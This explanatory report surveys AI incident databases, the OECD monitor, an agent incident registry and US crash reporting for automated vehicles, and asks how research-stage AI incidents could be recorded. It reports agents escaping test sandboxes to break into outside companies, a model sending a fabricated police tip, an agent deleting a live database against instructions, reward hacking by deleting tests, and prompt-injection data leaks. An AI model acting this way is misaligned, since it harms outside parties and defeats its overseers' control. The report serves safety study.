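# Incident databases for AI systems in use, and what a database for AI research and development would need

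## What is an AI incident database, and what is a research-stage incident?

An AI incident database is a collection of records about events in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system caused harm or nearly did. Its purpose is to help others avoid the same failures. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have long kept such records, and *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) credits systematic monitoring with safety improvements in all three. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists other uses for the records, including discovering new risks, checking whether a safety measure works, and estimating risk for insurers.

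Most existing AI incident databases cover deployed systems, meaning those that customers or the public already use, such as chatbots or driverless taxis. Research-stage incidents are accidents that happen earlier, while developers train a model, test it or use it internally. Outsiders have mostly heard about these only when a developer chose to publish an account.

### Incident, near miss and hazard

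There was no consensus definition of an AI "incident" as of July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. The paper's own working definition includes both real-world harm and near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not.

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, also includes both harms and near harms. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system "is implicated". "Alleged" means that the editors record what public sources claim, without ruling on whether every claim is true. A system is "implicated" unless the particular harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. This applies even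 if careless people also contributed.

An event counts as near harm only if the AI system helped start a chain of events that could easily have ended in harm, and something outside the system interrupted that chain. For example, the event qualifies if a robot behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power. It usually does not qualify if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because the safeguard worked as designed.

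The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, draws the line elsewhere. Writing for it, Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, reserve "incident" for actual harm. An incident is an event or series of events in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

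- injury or damage to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

A hazard is an event or circumstance, including a near miss, that "could plausibly lead to" such a result. If a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a scammer using a cloned voice, the AI Incident Database can list the event as an incident, but under the OECD's wording it is a hazard. Anyone comparing counts from the two should account for this difference. Perset and Aranda rank serious incidents, such as a death or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, above ordinary ones. The European Union's AI Act attaches its reporting duties to serious incidents.

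For research-stage events, the important word in the OECD's definition is "development". Perset and Aranda note that building a system can do harm before anyone deploys it widely. For example, training on proprietary material could infringe copyright. The same principle applies to more serious harms, and they add that hazards may be present at any stage of a system's life, including design and training.

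The AI Incident Database has no such word in its definition, and Atherton and McGregor presumptively exclude benchmark failures, model errors that stay inside testing, and security demonstrations that put no real target at risk. An editor can override the presumption when a source documents a concrete event with real harm or near harm. Still, an agent's failed attempt to get out of a test environment would probably not be recorded there as an incident, though it would plausibly count as a hazard under the OECD's wording. The default suits a catalogue of public harm but is a poor fit for a laboratory, where a built-in safeguard usually stops an accident. Other developers would want to hear about a case where the last safeguard held after two others had failed.

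### Events, reports and vulnerabilities

In the AI Incident Database, an incident is an event, and a report is a source document about it, such as a news article or a court filing. Editors attach all the reports they find about an incident to a single record. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance. If a local newspaper covers the obstruction and a regulator later opens an investigation into it, the database holds two reports but only one incident. Counting reports instead of incidents would make a failure covered by forty journalists look forty times as common as one covered by a single journalist.

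"Report" can also mean a formal notice that a company files with an authority, a sense that matters for the law. Such a notice is also one party's account, and the company may have reasons to play the event down.

A vulnerability is a weakness that may never do any harm. For example, a paper might show that a certain trick makes a whole class of models reveal private data, though no one may ever have tried it on a real victim. The AI Incident Database files such findings as "issues", separately from incidents. A weakness leads to an incident when an attacker exploits it harmfully, or when a credible chain of events would have harmed a real target and only an outside circumstance interrupted it. Likewise, in a laboratory, an open network port on a test machine is only a vulnerability until an agent connects through it to somebody else's computer.

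### From training to release

A model passes through four stages, which overlap in practice. In training, a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers, either to match examples or to earn a high score, called the reward, for doing tasks well. In evaluation, the developer or an outside tester measures what the model can do and whether it behaves safely, often in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. During internal use, the developer's staff work with the model, for instance to write code or help with research on the next model. At release, the developer makes the model available to customers or the public.

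Many of the systems at issue are agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions with tools, such as a browser or a command line, to complete a task. An agent can act on the world outside the developer's organization at any of the four stages if someone leaves it a way to do so.

Developers of the most capable AI models use them internally for weeks or months before the public knows they exist, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). The paper gives the example of Mythos Preview, a model with advanced capabilities relevant to cyberattack, which Anthropic had available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it publicly.

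To learn about that period later, outsiders depend on the documents a developer chooses to write. The usual document is a system card, in which the developer describes a model and its tests at release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that system cards may omit internal uses with no direct link to a particular release, such as continuing research or running evaluations. A periodic report on all internal use would close this gap, but it would add to the developer's work.

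A research-stage incident is an incident or near miss during training, evaluation or internal use, whether the fault lies with the model or with the people who run it. The definition includes human mistakes because a model's behavior depends so much on how people set up the work. Suppose an engineer rewards a coding model for passing tests, but forgets that the model can edit them. The model may learn to delete the hard tests, because the engineer mistakenly set up a reward that it can earn that way.

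A misconfigured test can do more immediate damage. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion column in TechRadar, the chief operating officer of the security firm Mitiga describes incidents at Anthropic in which a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left test machines on the live internet, although the models' instructions described an offline simulation. The incidents affected outside organisations. Such events would be hard to classify as only human error or only model misbehaviour, and a database that allowed just one of these causes would omit part of the explanation.

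### Who collects the records

There are three kinds of collection, and they differ in who supplies the information and who gets to see it.

Public catalogues, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, draw on information that is already public. The OECD's monitor finds its incidents and hazards in reputable news outlets (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*). Anyone can consult these catalogues, and the company concerned does not have to cooperate. However, Mengesha and colleagues observe that news-based databases capture only a fraction of AI harms, and that they over-represent sudden, dramatic events in English-language coverage at the expense of slow and diffuse ones. The problem is worse for research-stage events, because journalists cannot report what happened on a company's private servers until someone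 discloses it.

Compulsory filings are incident reports that the law requires companies to send to a regulator. They can reveal things that no newspaper would find, but they cover only events above a legal reporting threshold. Mengesha and colleagues call the existing duties narrow and fragmented. The EU's duties apply to "high-risk" systems and to general-purpose models that pose "systemic" risks, and the reports go to different authorities with no mandate to combine or publish them. California's law, and New York's from 2027, apply to only a handful of developers and cover only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss-of-control events. Neither law requires the reports to be published.

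In a confidential learning system, participants tell one another what went wrong, or nearly did, on the understanding that nobody will use the information against them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has run such an exchange among Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI since they signed an agreement in March 2025. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the agreement covers exploitable flaws in models, threats of unauthorised access or manipulation, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes. The Forum says the exchange led to concrete improvements at member firms in its first year, but it does not describe any of them, and outsiders cannot check the claim.

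### Sharing, reporting and responding

The same brief separates three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is the continuous exchange of information among developers, researchers and governments so that they can learn before something goes wrong. In incident reporting, a company formally notifies an authority of a particular event within a set period, usually because it must. Incident response means containing the event and repairing the damage as it unfolds, and the developer's own technical, legal and security teams do most of this work.

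A confidential exchange is used for information sharing, and a regulator's files come from incident reporting. Public catalogues belong to neither activity, because their editors work outside the organizations involved. Incident response may not produce a collection at all, but any good record made later draws on the logs that the response team preserves.

Based on this distinction, the Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will tell competitors less about near misses if doing so can trigger a duty to tell the government. It also warns that reports will be hasty and unreliable if they are due before companies can finish investigating. Requiring companies to report incidents, it adds, does not provide the staff to act on those reports.

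The Forum concludes from this that near misses generally belong in voluntary channels and that compulsory reporting should be limited to precisely defined events. This conclusion suits its members, who would have to file the reports. The argument still has some merit, because a regulator that receives thousands of trivial reports may miss a serious one. But a voluntary channel receives only what its participants choose to send, and outsiders can't tell what they withheld.

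### An invented case: one email

Suppose a developer tests an AI agent by having it do the purchasing for a fictional factory with fictional suppliers. An engineer has forgotten to disconnect the test machine from the internet. The agent has instructions to use only the fictional suppliers, but when none of them answers, it looks up a real company and emails an order for 4,000 ball bearings. A clerk there begins to prepare the shipment, but cancels it on finding that the delivery address does not exist. The next morning, the developer's staff notice the email in the logs, stop the agent, disconnect the machine and telephone the company to apologise. These steps are incident response, and they leave open the question of where to record the incident.

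The event would reach a public catalogue only if the developer, the clerk or a reporter made it public. There would then be a fair case for including it in the AI Incident Database as near harm, because it involved a real outside party and the company was heading for a loss until a person with no connection to the system stopped it. The presumption against errors that stay inside testing would not apply, because the email left the test. The case would be much weaker if the message had gone straight to a spam folder. The event would be a hazard under the OECD's wording either way.

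A regulator would almost certainly not receive it. A cancelled order for ball bearings is very different from the events these laws were written to address, though lawyers might argue over whether an unapproved email amounts to loss of control.

The remaining route, confidential reporting, fits best. On October 16, 2026, three US agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the National Security Agency (NSA), published voluntary guidance on incidents in training and evaluation. The agencies ask organisations to share "control incidents" and near misses with a centre at NIST and another at the NSA, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Control incidents, as described in the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, are roughly significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise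 its operator's limits, and the agencies' examples include unauthorised communication with outside parties. The developer could send its account to these centres without waiting for press coverage or meeting a legal threshold, but it could also choose not to report.

All of this assumes that somebody reads the logs. The Mitiga executive's TechRadar column cites a real message that took far longer to detect. According to Anthropic, one of its models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on July 18, and nobody detected it for 72 days.

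The company would receive the same order, and the clerk would waste the same hour, if the instructions told the agent to email its supplier and the engineer had typed in a real company's address by mistake. But the agent would then have done as it was told, so this would not be a control incident under the agencies' wording. It also would not fit easily into any of the Frontier Model Forum's three categories. The lesson, to check every address before a test begins, would be useful to other developers, but none of these channels has an obvious place for it.

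## What databases exist for deployed AI systems, and how do they work?

Public catalogues are the easiest of these channels to examine because anyone can read the entries and the rules behind them. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor both rely mainly on news coverage, but by mid-2026 the monitor had about ten times as many entries. Much of the difference arises because people edit the AI Incident Database, while software compiles the monitor.

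### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database began in 2019 as a merger of three lists of AI failures compiled by Roman Yampolskiy, Catherine Olsson and Sam Yoon. According to its *Database Roadmap*, that first collection included more than 1,000 reports on its incidents.

Anyone can submit a source. The form asks for its web address, title, author, dates and full text. Suppose a lawyer files a bankruptcy motion with citations that a chatbot invented, a legal newspaper covers it, and a reader sends in the article. An editor first searches for the same event under the names of the firm, the case and the tool. If a record already exists, the editor attaches the article to it. Otherwise the editor applies five questions from the guide by Atherton and McGregor:

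- Did a specific event happen, or does the source only describe a risk or a trend?
- Can the editor identify an AI system, even if nobody knows the exact model?
- Did that system help cause the event?
- Did somebody suffer harm, or come close to it, beyond ordinary inconvenience?
- Does at least one source support the essential facts?

The motion with invented citations qualifies as an incident because the lawyer filed it. If a colleague had caught the citations in a private draft, the editors would normally treat them as a product error or an "issue".

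The editor then writes the record, which has a cautious title, a description of about 500 characters and a date, and names the systems involved, their developer, the deployer and the harmed parties. Here the date is the day of the filing, the law firm is the deployer, and the harmed parties include everyone in the case who had to deal with the errors. If the firm has not disclosed which tool it used, the editor names no company as developer, because under the guide, editors may not guess from a product's popularity. Editors prefer to base a record on a primary document, such as a court filing or a company's disclosure. If there isn't one, they look for independent reporting that is free to read.

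Some failures repeat too often for the editors to process each one by hand. A popular chatbot that invents facts only rarely will still mislead thousands of people. The editors therefore group "variants" under the first such incident. Variants are separate events that involve the same system and have substantially similar causes and harms. The editors may still open a new record if grouping would hide a distinct victim or place. A count of records may therefore include some repeats of a failure and omit others.

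Other harms have no clear start or end. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many children went into foster care. It is unclear when the authorities began using the algorithm, and hard to say when the harm ended. The database has a single record for the whole affair, so it counts the same as one bad court filing in a tally of incidents.

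The rules for accepting reports also change. The AI Incident Database describes its criteria as adaptive, meaning that editors accept or reject reports under a growing set of rules. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed the separate category for issues because two years of submissions that did not qualify as incidents had piled up in the review queue. Comparisons across years therefore have to allow for changes in the criteria.

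The AI Incident Database held more than 750 incidents when Paeth and colleagues wrote their paper for a 2025 conference. Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 in 2026. By that autumn, the database's *AI agent system developers* page listed a record numbered 1846. Record numbers don't give the total number of incidents, because editors retire a number when they merge two records.

This growth is hard to interpret because so much of it depends on one person. Mengesha and colleagues report 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors and the rest from anonymous ones. Most contributors come across an article and send it in. But in July 2026, the AI Incident Database's *About* page credited the lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 3,336 reports and 902 new incidents, more than half of the total in each case. The monthly count of AI incidents would probably fall if he took a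 month off, even though AI would be no safer.

### Sorting incidents by harm and cause

The basic record contains little about why a system failed. The database lets outside groups add this detail by applying their own classification schemes, or taxonomies. Each taxonomy has its own editor, so contributors don't all have to agree on a single scheme.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, built a taxonomy of harm. Its annotators separate tangible harm (observable injury, loss or damage) from intangible harm, which usually isn't directly observable and often depends on social norms. They also record whether the harm occurred, nearly occurred or only might occur.

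The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy covers the causes of incidents. Annotators record the system's purpose, the techniques it used and the technical failures that led to the harm. News articles seldom contain enough detail to determine these with certainty, so annotators label each answer "known" or "potential", quote the passage they relied on and explain their reasoning. For example, an article might report that a car braked suddenly on an empty motorway. An engineer could add a misread shadow as a potential cause, and a later investigation could change the label to "known" or rule that cause out.

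Both taxonomies cover only a fraction of the database. Paeth and colleagues report that 214 incidents had CSET classifications and 188 had GMF classifications when the total was above 750. Classifying incidents takes expert time, and some incidents don't fit. For example, a fraudster's deepfake software may work exactly as intended, which leaves no technical failure to classify under GMF. Annotators also disagree, and although CSET's team reduced the variation between them by repeatedly refining its definitions and examples, some remained.

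The MIT AI Incident Tracker reclassifies the AI Incident Database's records by cause, area of risk and severity of harm, according to *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026). This makes the records easier to sort, but because both sources cover the same events, a trend found in one is not independent confirmation of the same trend in the other.

### The OECD's monitor and AIAAIC

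The OECD's monitor draws its entries from news articles instead of submissions. According to Mengesha and colleagues, a news intelligence platform supplies clusters of articles that appear to be about the same AI-related event, and large language models then classify each cluster as an incident, a hazard or unrelated material. Each published entry has an AI-generated summary, an explanation of its label and a notice that the content does not represent the OECD's official views. In 2026 the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

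Automation makes this breadth practical, but it also introduces errors that a human editor would probably catch. The software processes news in a rolling four-day window, so it may treat two articles about one event as two events if they appear more than four days apart. Coverage of a serious incident often lasts much longer. A newspaper may report a death in March, cover the lawsuit over it in June and mention it in a feature on the dangers of chatbots in October, and each article could become a separate entry. The filters also let through articles about general trends or possible vulnerabilities rather than particular events.

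Researchers have trouble correcting for this because they can't download the whole monitor. Its website lets users export up to 100 results at a time, so Mengesha and colleagues had to request results for one period after another and join the files.

The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC) is another hand-compiled catalogue. Its scope is wider than the AI Incident Database's because it includes public controversies as well as incidents, and automated systems whether or not they use AI. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* points out that the three catalogues have separate definitions and taxonomies, which makes comparable research difficult.

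### One event in two catalogues

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and tools. Both catalogues cover the attack.

The AI Incident Database has one record of the incident, *Incident 1604*. On July 24, the database's *ExploitGym* page, which lists incidents involving the test of that name, showed three reports attached to the record. By autumn there were twelve, including statements from both companies, newspaper articles and a technical reconstruction by outside researchers. The editor dated the record July 11, inferring the date from Hugging Face's account of an intrusion over a weekend, and added a note explaining the choice.

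The OECD's monitor has at least three entries for the same attack. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), dated July 25, places the attack on July 11 to 13. OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026), dated July 26, places it on July 22. OpenAI had publicly attributed the attack to its models on July 21, so the software may have recorded the date of the news as the date of the event. OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026) is dated July 28, after news broke of a victim at a second technology company.

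The four-day window does not seem to explain this split, since all three entries fall within four days of one another. The news platform may already have put the articles into separate clusters. Anyone who counted entries without reading them would count three rogue-agent attacks in one week, on two different dates.

The AI Incident Database's editors attached a Reuters article about the Modal Labs customer to their single record, but listed only OpenAI and Hugging Face as harmed parties. A researcher who searched that field for victims would miss the customer, who appears in the title of the OECD's third entry.

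Human editors also decide where one incident stops and the next begins. They put the attack on Hugging Face and the compromise of the Modal Labs customer into one record, but gave each of three failures in Anthropic's security evaluations its own record. Another record covers agents from both Anthropic and OpenAI that misbehaved in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. Each choice is defensible under the guide, but an editor who drew the boundaries differently would get a different number of "laboratory incidents in 2026".

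### What the counts can show

Mengesha and colleagues give three reasons a count of incidents can rise. AI systems may do more harm per use, people may use them more, or journalists and others may report more of the harm that occurs. The raw total doesn't show which of these caused an increase.

Before an event reaches a catalogue, somebody also has to detect the harm, recognise that AI played a part, make a record and tell someone who will report it. The people who run the catalogue then have to find the report and judge it to be within scope. A fatal crash involving a driverless car is likely to be catalogued, but a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain neighbourhoods may not be.

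To test the two catalogues, the researchers searched both for cases in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among US users. In the OECD's monitor, the number of matching entries rose from 8 in 2024 to 77 in 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and articles about general trends, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

The AI Incident Database had fewer matches, two in 2024 and twelve in 2025, but they varied widely in how many instances of harm each covered. Both 2024 records described one person's suicide. The 2025 records included one about an OpenAI statement on how many users showed signs of suicidal thoughts, and another about harmful chatbot personas across several platforms. The researchers used a language model to estimate how many instances of harm each record covered. The estimated total rose from 2 in 2024 to between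 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, and almost all of the increase came from those two records.

The researchers then tried to estimate the scale from other data, mainly OpenAI's published figures on its users and on how well its models respond in such conversations. They estimated that there were about 4 million relevant US conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, and that chatbots responded badly in 2.4 million of these in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. On these estimates, the total harm rose even though the share of bad responses fell from about 60% to about a third.

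These estimates are rough because they extend one company's figures to every chatbot. The response rates also come from conversations that OpenAI described as "challenging", so ordinary conversations may go better. The researchers' simulation gave only a 58.6% probability to their conclusion that use grew while harm per conversation fell. But even if the estimates are ten times too high, the catalogues recorded a tiny fraction of the cases, and neither could have shown that harm per conversation might be falling.

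A well-sourced entry in these catalogues shows that a type of failure can happen, and often gives enough detail to help an engineer look for it elsewhere. A cleaned count also gives a minimum number of cases. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers against using counts to compare safety rates without defensible exposure data. A company may have more records than its rivals because it has more products or gets more press attention.

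### A registry for agents

A report that an agent deleted a database is of limited use to other developers if they don't know what led to the deletion. They need to know, for example, whether an attacker planted instructions in a web page or the agent acted unprompted, and whether a person had to approve the command. The general catalogues do not consistently require these details. In September 2026, Kumar and colleagues at the software company Anaconda completed a registry with specific fields for them.

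The team searched 17 kinds of source, including existing incident databases, security advisories, researchers' disclosures, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. After it merged 115 duplicates, 487 records remained, covering disclosures from 2022 to September 5, 2026. Each record has a working source and a word-for-word quotation that supports it. The team set aside another 52 leads because it could not retrieve any evidence for them.

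Among other things, each record has fields for:

- the kind of system, such as a coding agent or a browser agent
- how much independence the agent exercised in the event
- what set off the failure
- whether the agent acted, or a person acted on its output
- what safeguard existed, if the source mentions one
- whether a real party suffered the consequences

The final field separates realised harm from other events. In July 2025, a coding agent on the programming platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a crafted email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak private data. The registry includes both but codes only the Replit case as realised harm, because nobody documented a customer who lost data through the email attack.

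Of the 487 records, 184 (38%) involved realised harm. This percentage is a poor measure of how dangerous agents are, because it depends mostly on who reported the events. Researchers' demonstrations and responsible disclosures of flaws make up 285 records, of which only 5 involved realised harm. The other 202 records cover attacks in the wild and failures without an attacker, and 179 of these involved realised harm. One security researcher could lower the overall percentage by publishing more demonstrations. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 75 came from a single research website, and none of those 75 involved realised harm.

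The same problem affects what looks like the registry's most striking result. Within that narrower set, 8% of records about assistants involve realised harm, compared with 54% of records about fully autonomous agents. This gap doesn't show that autonomy makes agents far more dangerous, because most of the assistant records come from researchers who were looking for flaws, while more than half of the records on autonomous agents come from attacks and failures in real use. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the full catalogue for how events came to light, the figures were 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous systems. Some of the groups used in this adjustment contain only one or two records, so it can't prove that autonomy makes no difference either.

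A more dependable finding is that InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents, omits failures that involve no attacker. In every case, an attacker hides instructions in the data that the agent reads. Kumar and colleagues compared these cases with the registry's 92 failures without an attacker, which include destructive commands and posts that nobody asked for. Of those 92 failures, 87 caused actual harm, yet a developer who relied on InjecAgent alone would never test for them. The finding requires only proof that such failures occur, so it doesn't depend on a failure rate.

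The registry's second reviewer could see the first curator's labels while checking them, so the check does not measure whether two people would independently agree. Anaconda also sells security products for agents, which the paper acknowledges as a conflict of interest. A more basic limit is that the sources do not show whether a safeguard worked for 390 of the 487 records, and the level of tool access is unknown in every record. A developer would often have this information in its own logs.

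### Do laboratory incidents appear?

Several of the 2026 laboratory incidents appear in the AI Incident Database. The table lists eight, with the number of reports attached to each by autumn.

| Record | Reported event | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1604 | OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation | 12 |
| 1627 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 entered a real company's systems during an evaluation | 16 |
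| 1628 | Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems | 16 |
| 1629 | An Anthropic research model scanned about 9,000 internet targets and compromised a real company's application | 16 |
| 1633 | Anthropic and OpenAI agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet during UK government tests | 4 |
| 1649 | A Meta model exploited a flaw in an outside service during an evaluation | 3 |
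| 1707 | An OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian Medicare statistics portal during a research task | 6 |
| 1803 | An OpenAI research agent compromised one of the company's internal servers during an evaluation | 1 |

In seven of the eight records, the agent reached systems or networks outside the developer's own. This fits the editors' presumption against including failures that stay inside testing. The exception is record 1803, for which the AI Incident Database lists OpenAI as the harmed party. The editors will evidently accept actual damage inside a laboratory, though a failed attempt would probably still not qualify.

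The dates in the table's records also depend on what developers publish. All three Anthropic records are dated July 30, 2026. Three separate evaluations are unlikely to have gone wrong on the same day, so this is more likely the date the incidents became public. The guide allows such a substitute when the true date is unavailable, but researchers cannot use it to work out how long the incidents went unnoticed.

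Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems and disclosed it on July 16, five days before OpenAI publicly attributed it to its own models. The public would have known that an intrusion had occurred even if OpenAI had stayed silent. When an agent damages only its developer's own server, or learns during training to cheat on its tasks, there may be no witness outside the company. Neither catalogue is then likely to find the event unless the developer announces it or an employee leaks it.

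The AI Incident Database may have one way to include incidents that the press has not covered. According to the database, a variant of a known incident need not have appeared anywhere else, so a developer could in principle submit a second sandbox escape that resembled a known one. However, a variant must involve the same system and have similar causes and harms, which rules out most new kinds of failure, and the developer would have to volunteer it. According to the database, a potential future project is to have a research associate encourage companies to disclose the incident data that they already analyse internally.

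## What has compulsory reporting shown for automated vehicles and for laboratories?

Since 2021, a US federal order has required companies that make or operate automated vehicles to report certain crashes, including crashes of prototypes under test. US laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens must also report accidental releases to the government, even if nothing leaves the building. Both schemes cover work done before there is a product, so they are useful comparisons for AI research.

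### The federal order on crashes

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, issued its Standing General Order 2021-01 in 2021 and has amended it three times. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025, and runs until April 2028. It requires reports only from the companies that NHTSA names in it, not from private owners or drivers. There were 106 named companies in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026).

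The order covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system (ADS), such as the one in Waymo's driverless taxis, does all of the driving in at least some conditions. A Level 2 system, such as Ford's BlueCruise, steers and controls speed, but a human driver must stay fully engaged. A crash is reportable only if it happened on a public road and the system was on at any point from 30 seconds before the crash to the end of the crash. A company is therefore not exempt from reporting if its system handed control back to the driver just before impact.

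The company must report a crash within five days of learning of it if somebody died or went to hospital for treatment, an airbag inflated, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For an ADS, the same deadline applies if any vehicle needed towing. The company must report other ADS crashes that damage property by the 15th of the following month, but only if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, the automated vehicle was the only one involved, or it struck another vehicle or object.

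If a car taps a robotaxi waiting at a red light and causes $400 of damage, the robotaxi company does not have to report it. If the robotaxi rolls into the other car and causes the same damage, the company must file a monthly report. If the first collision sends the robotaxi's passenger to hospital, the company must report it within five days, even though the robotaxi was not at fault.

Companies must report alleged facts before they have verified them, and update the report if they learn something materially different. Late, incomplete or untruthful reports can bring civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

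The 2025 amendment made the duty lighter in several ways, which NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* set out.

| Event | Before June 16, 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment or vulnerable road user | One day, with an update within ten days | Five days, with updates only for new information |
| Airbag inflated | Five days | Five days |
| Vehicle towed away | Five days, for ADS and Level 2 | Five days, for ADS only |
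| Less serious ADS crash | Monthly report on every crash | Monthly report on crashes that meet the damage rules |
| No crashes in a month | Report confirming this | No report |
| Several companies responsible for one vehicle | Each reports | One reports, unless another has different information |

According to NHTSA, the one-day deadline kept companies' staff on call through weekends and holidays, while the agency often began its own follow-up several days later. The agency estimates that companies will now spend 19,208 hours a year on reporting, down from 31,319.

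Before Donald Trump's second term began, his transition team recommended repealing the order, according to Engadget's *Trump’s team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes*, which relays a Reuters report. By then, investigators had used the data to look into crashes involving six companies. NHTSA now plans to make the order a permanent regulation.

### What the public can see

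NHTSA posts the reports online and updates them monthly. It removes personal details, the last six digits of the vehicle's identification number, and the day of the crash. A company can also ask NHTSA to withhold three items as confidential business information: the version of the automation software, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative (a free-text account of what happened).

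The narrative is the most useful of these to an outsider because it shows differences between crashes that a bare count would hide. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (Understanding AI, 2026) draws on dozens of Waymo's narratives and focuses on 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. But in one case, a Waymo stopped in a freeway lane after a routing error, and two other vehicles collided when one tried to get around it.

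Outsiders cannot do the same for Tesla's robotaxis in Austin. Tesla withheld the narrative of every crash, according to the Ukrainian news site 24tv.ua's *Статистика аварий Tesla Robotaxi оказалась хуже, чем у обычных водителей*, which summarises reporting by Electrek. Readers could learn that a car struck a cyclist, but not how. Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation, told NHTSA that details of a crash on a public road should "rarely, if ever, be considered confidential". NHTSA kept the three exceptions and replied that federal law limits what it can release.

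A crash narrative can still be informative with identifying details removed. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces one from Atlanta in October 2026 with the day and street names blacked out. According to the narrative, the Waymo had stopped for a pickup truck coming the wrong way down a one-way street, and the truck's trailer scraped it during a turn. An engineer could build a test from this account.

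### Why a crash count means little without miles

NHTSA expects about 5,425 reportable ADS crashes and 3,704 reportable Level 2 crashes a year. Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025, and 186 in 2026 by early October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). These crash counts cannot show whether the cars became more dangerous, because Waymo also put many more of them on the road.

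A comparison of two companies makes the problem clearer. Tesla reported nine robotaxi crashes in Austin between July and November 2025, over about 500,000 miles. The Los Angeles Times puts Waymo's rate in 2026 at fewer than six crashes per million miles. Waymo had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026, and Waymo puts the total at 271.3 million by the end of June, so it drove 50.7 million in those three months. The calculation is then:

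- Tesla: 9 crashes ÷ 0.5 million miles = 18 crashes per million miles
- Waymo: fewer than 6 crashes per million miles × 50.7 million miles = fewer than about 304 crashes

Waymo could therefore have had more than thirty times as many crashes as Tesla in a shorter period, with a crash rate less than a third of Tesla's. Ranking the two companies by number of crashes would put them in the wrong order.

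The rates are not conclusive either. Nine crashes is a small sample, compatible with a true rate of about 8 to 34 per million miles (a 95% interval, assuming crashes occur independently). Tesla's cars also had a human monitor on board, and the two companies drove in different places and months. City driving is harder, so a shift toward it could raise crashes per mile even if the software stayed just as good. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critical newsletter, notes that the city share of miles on Tesla's driver-assistance software rose from 36% to 42% in about a year.

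Changes to the reporting threshold can also make a trend misleading. The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo's rate fell from about 57 crashes per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. In 2023, companies had to report every ADS crash, but since June 2025 they have not had to report many light knocks to stationary cars. Waymo's driving may well have improved, but the two rates count different sets of crashes. Waymo (2025) noted the change in the release notes for its safety data. A fair comparison would apply the new threshold to the old crashes.

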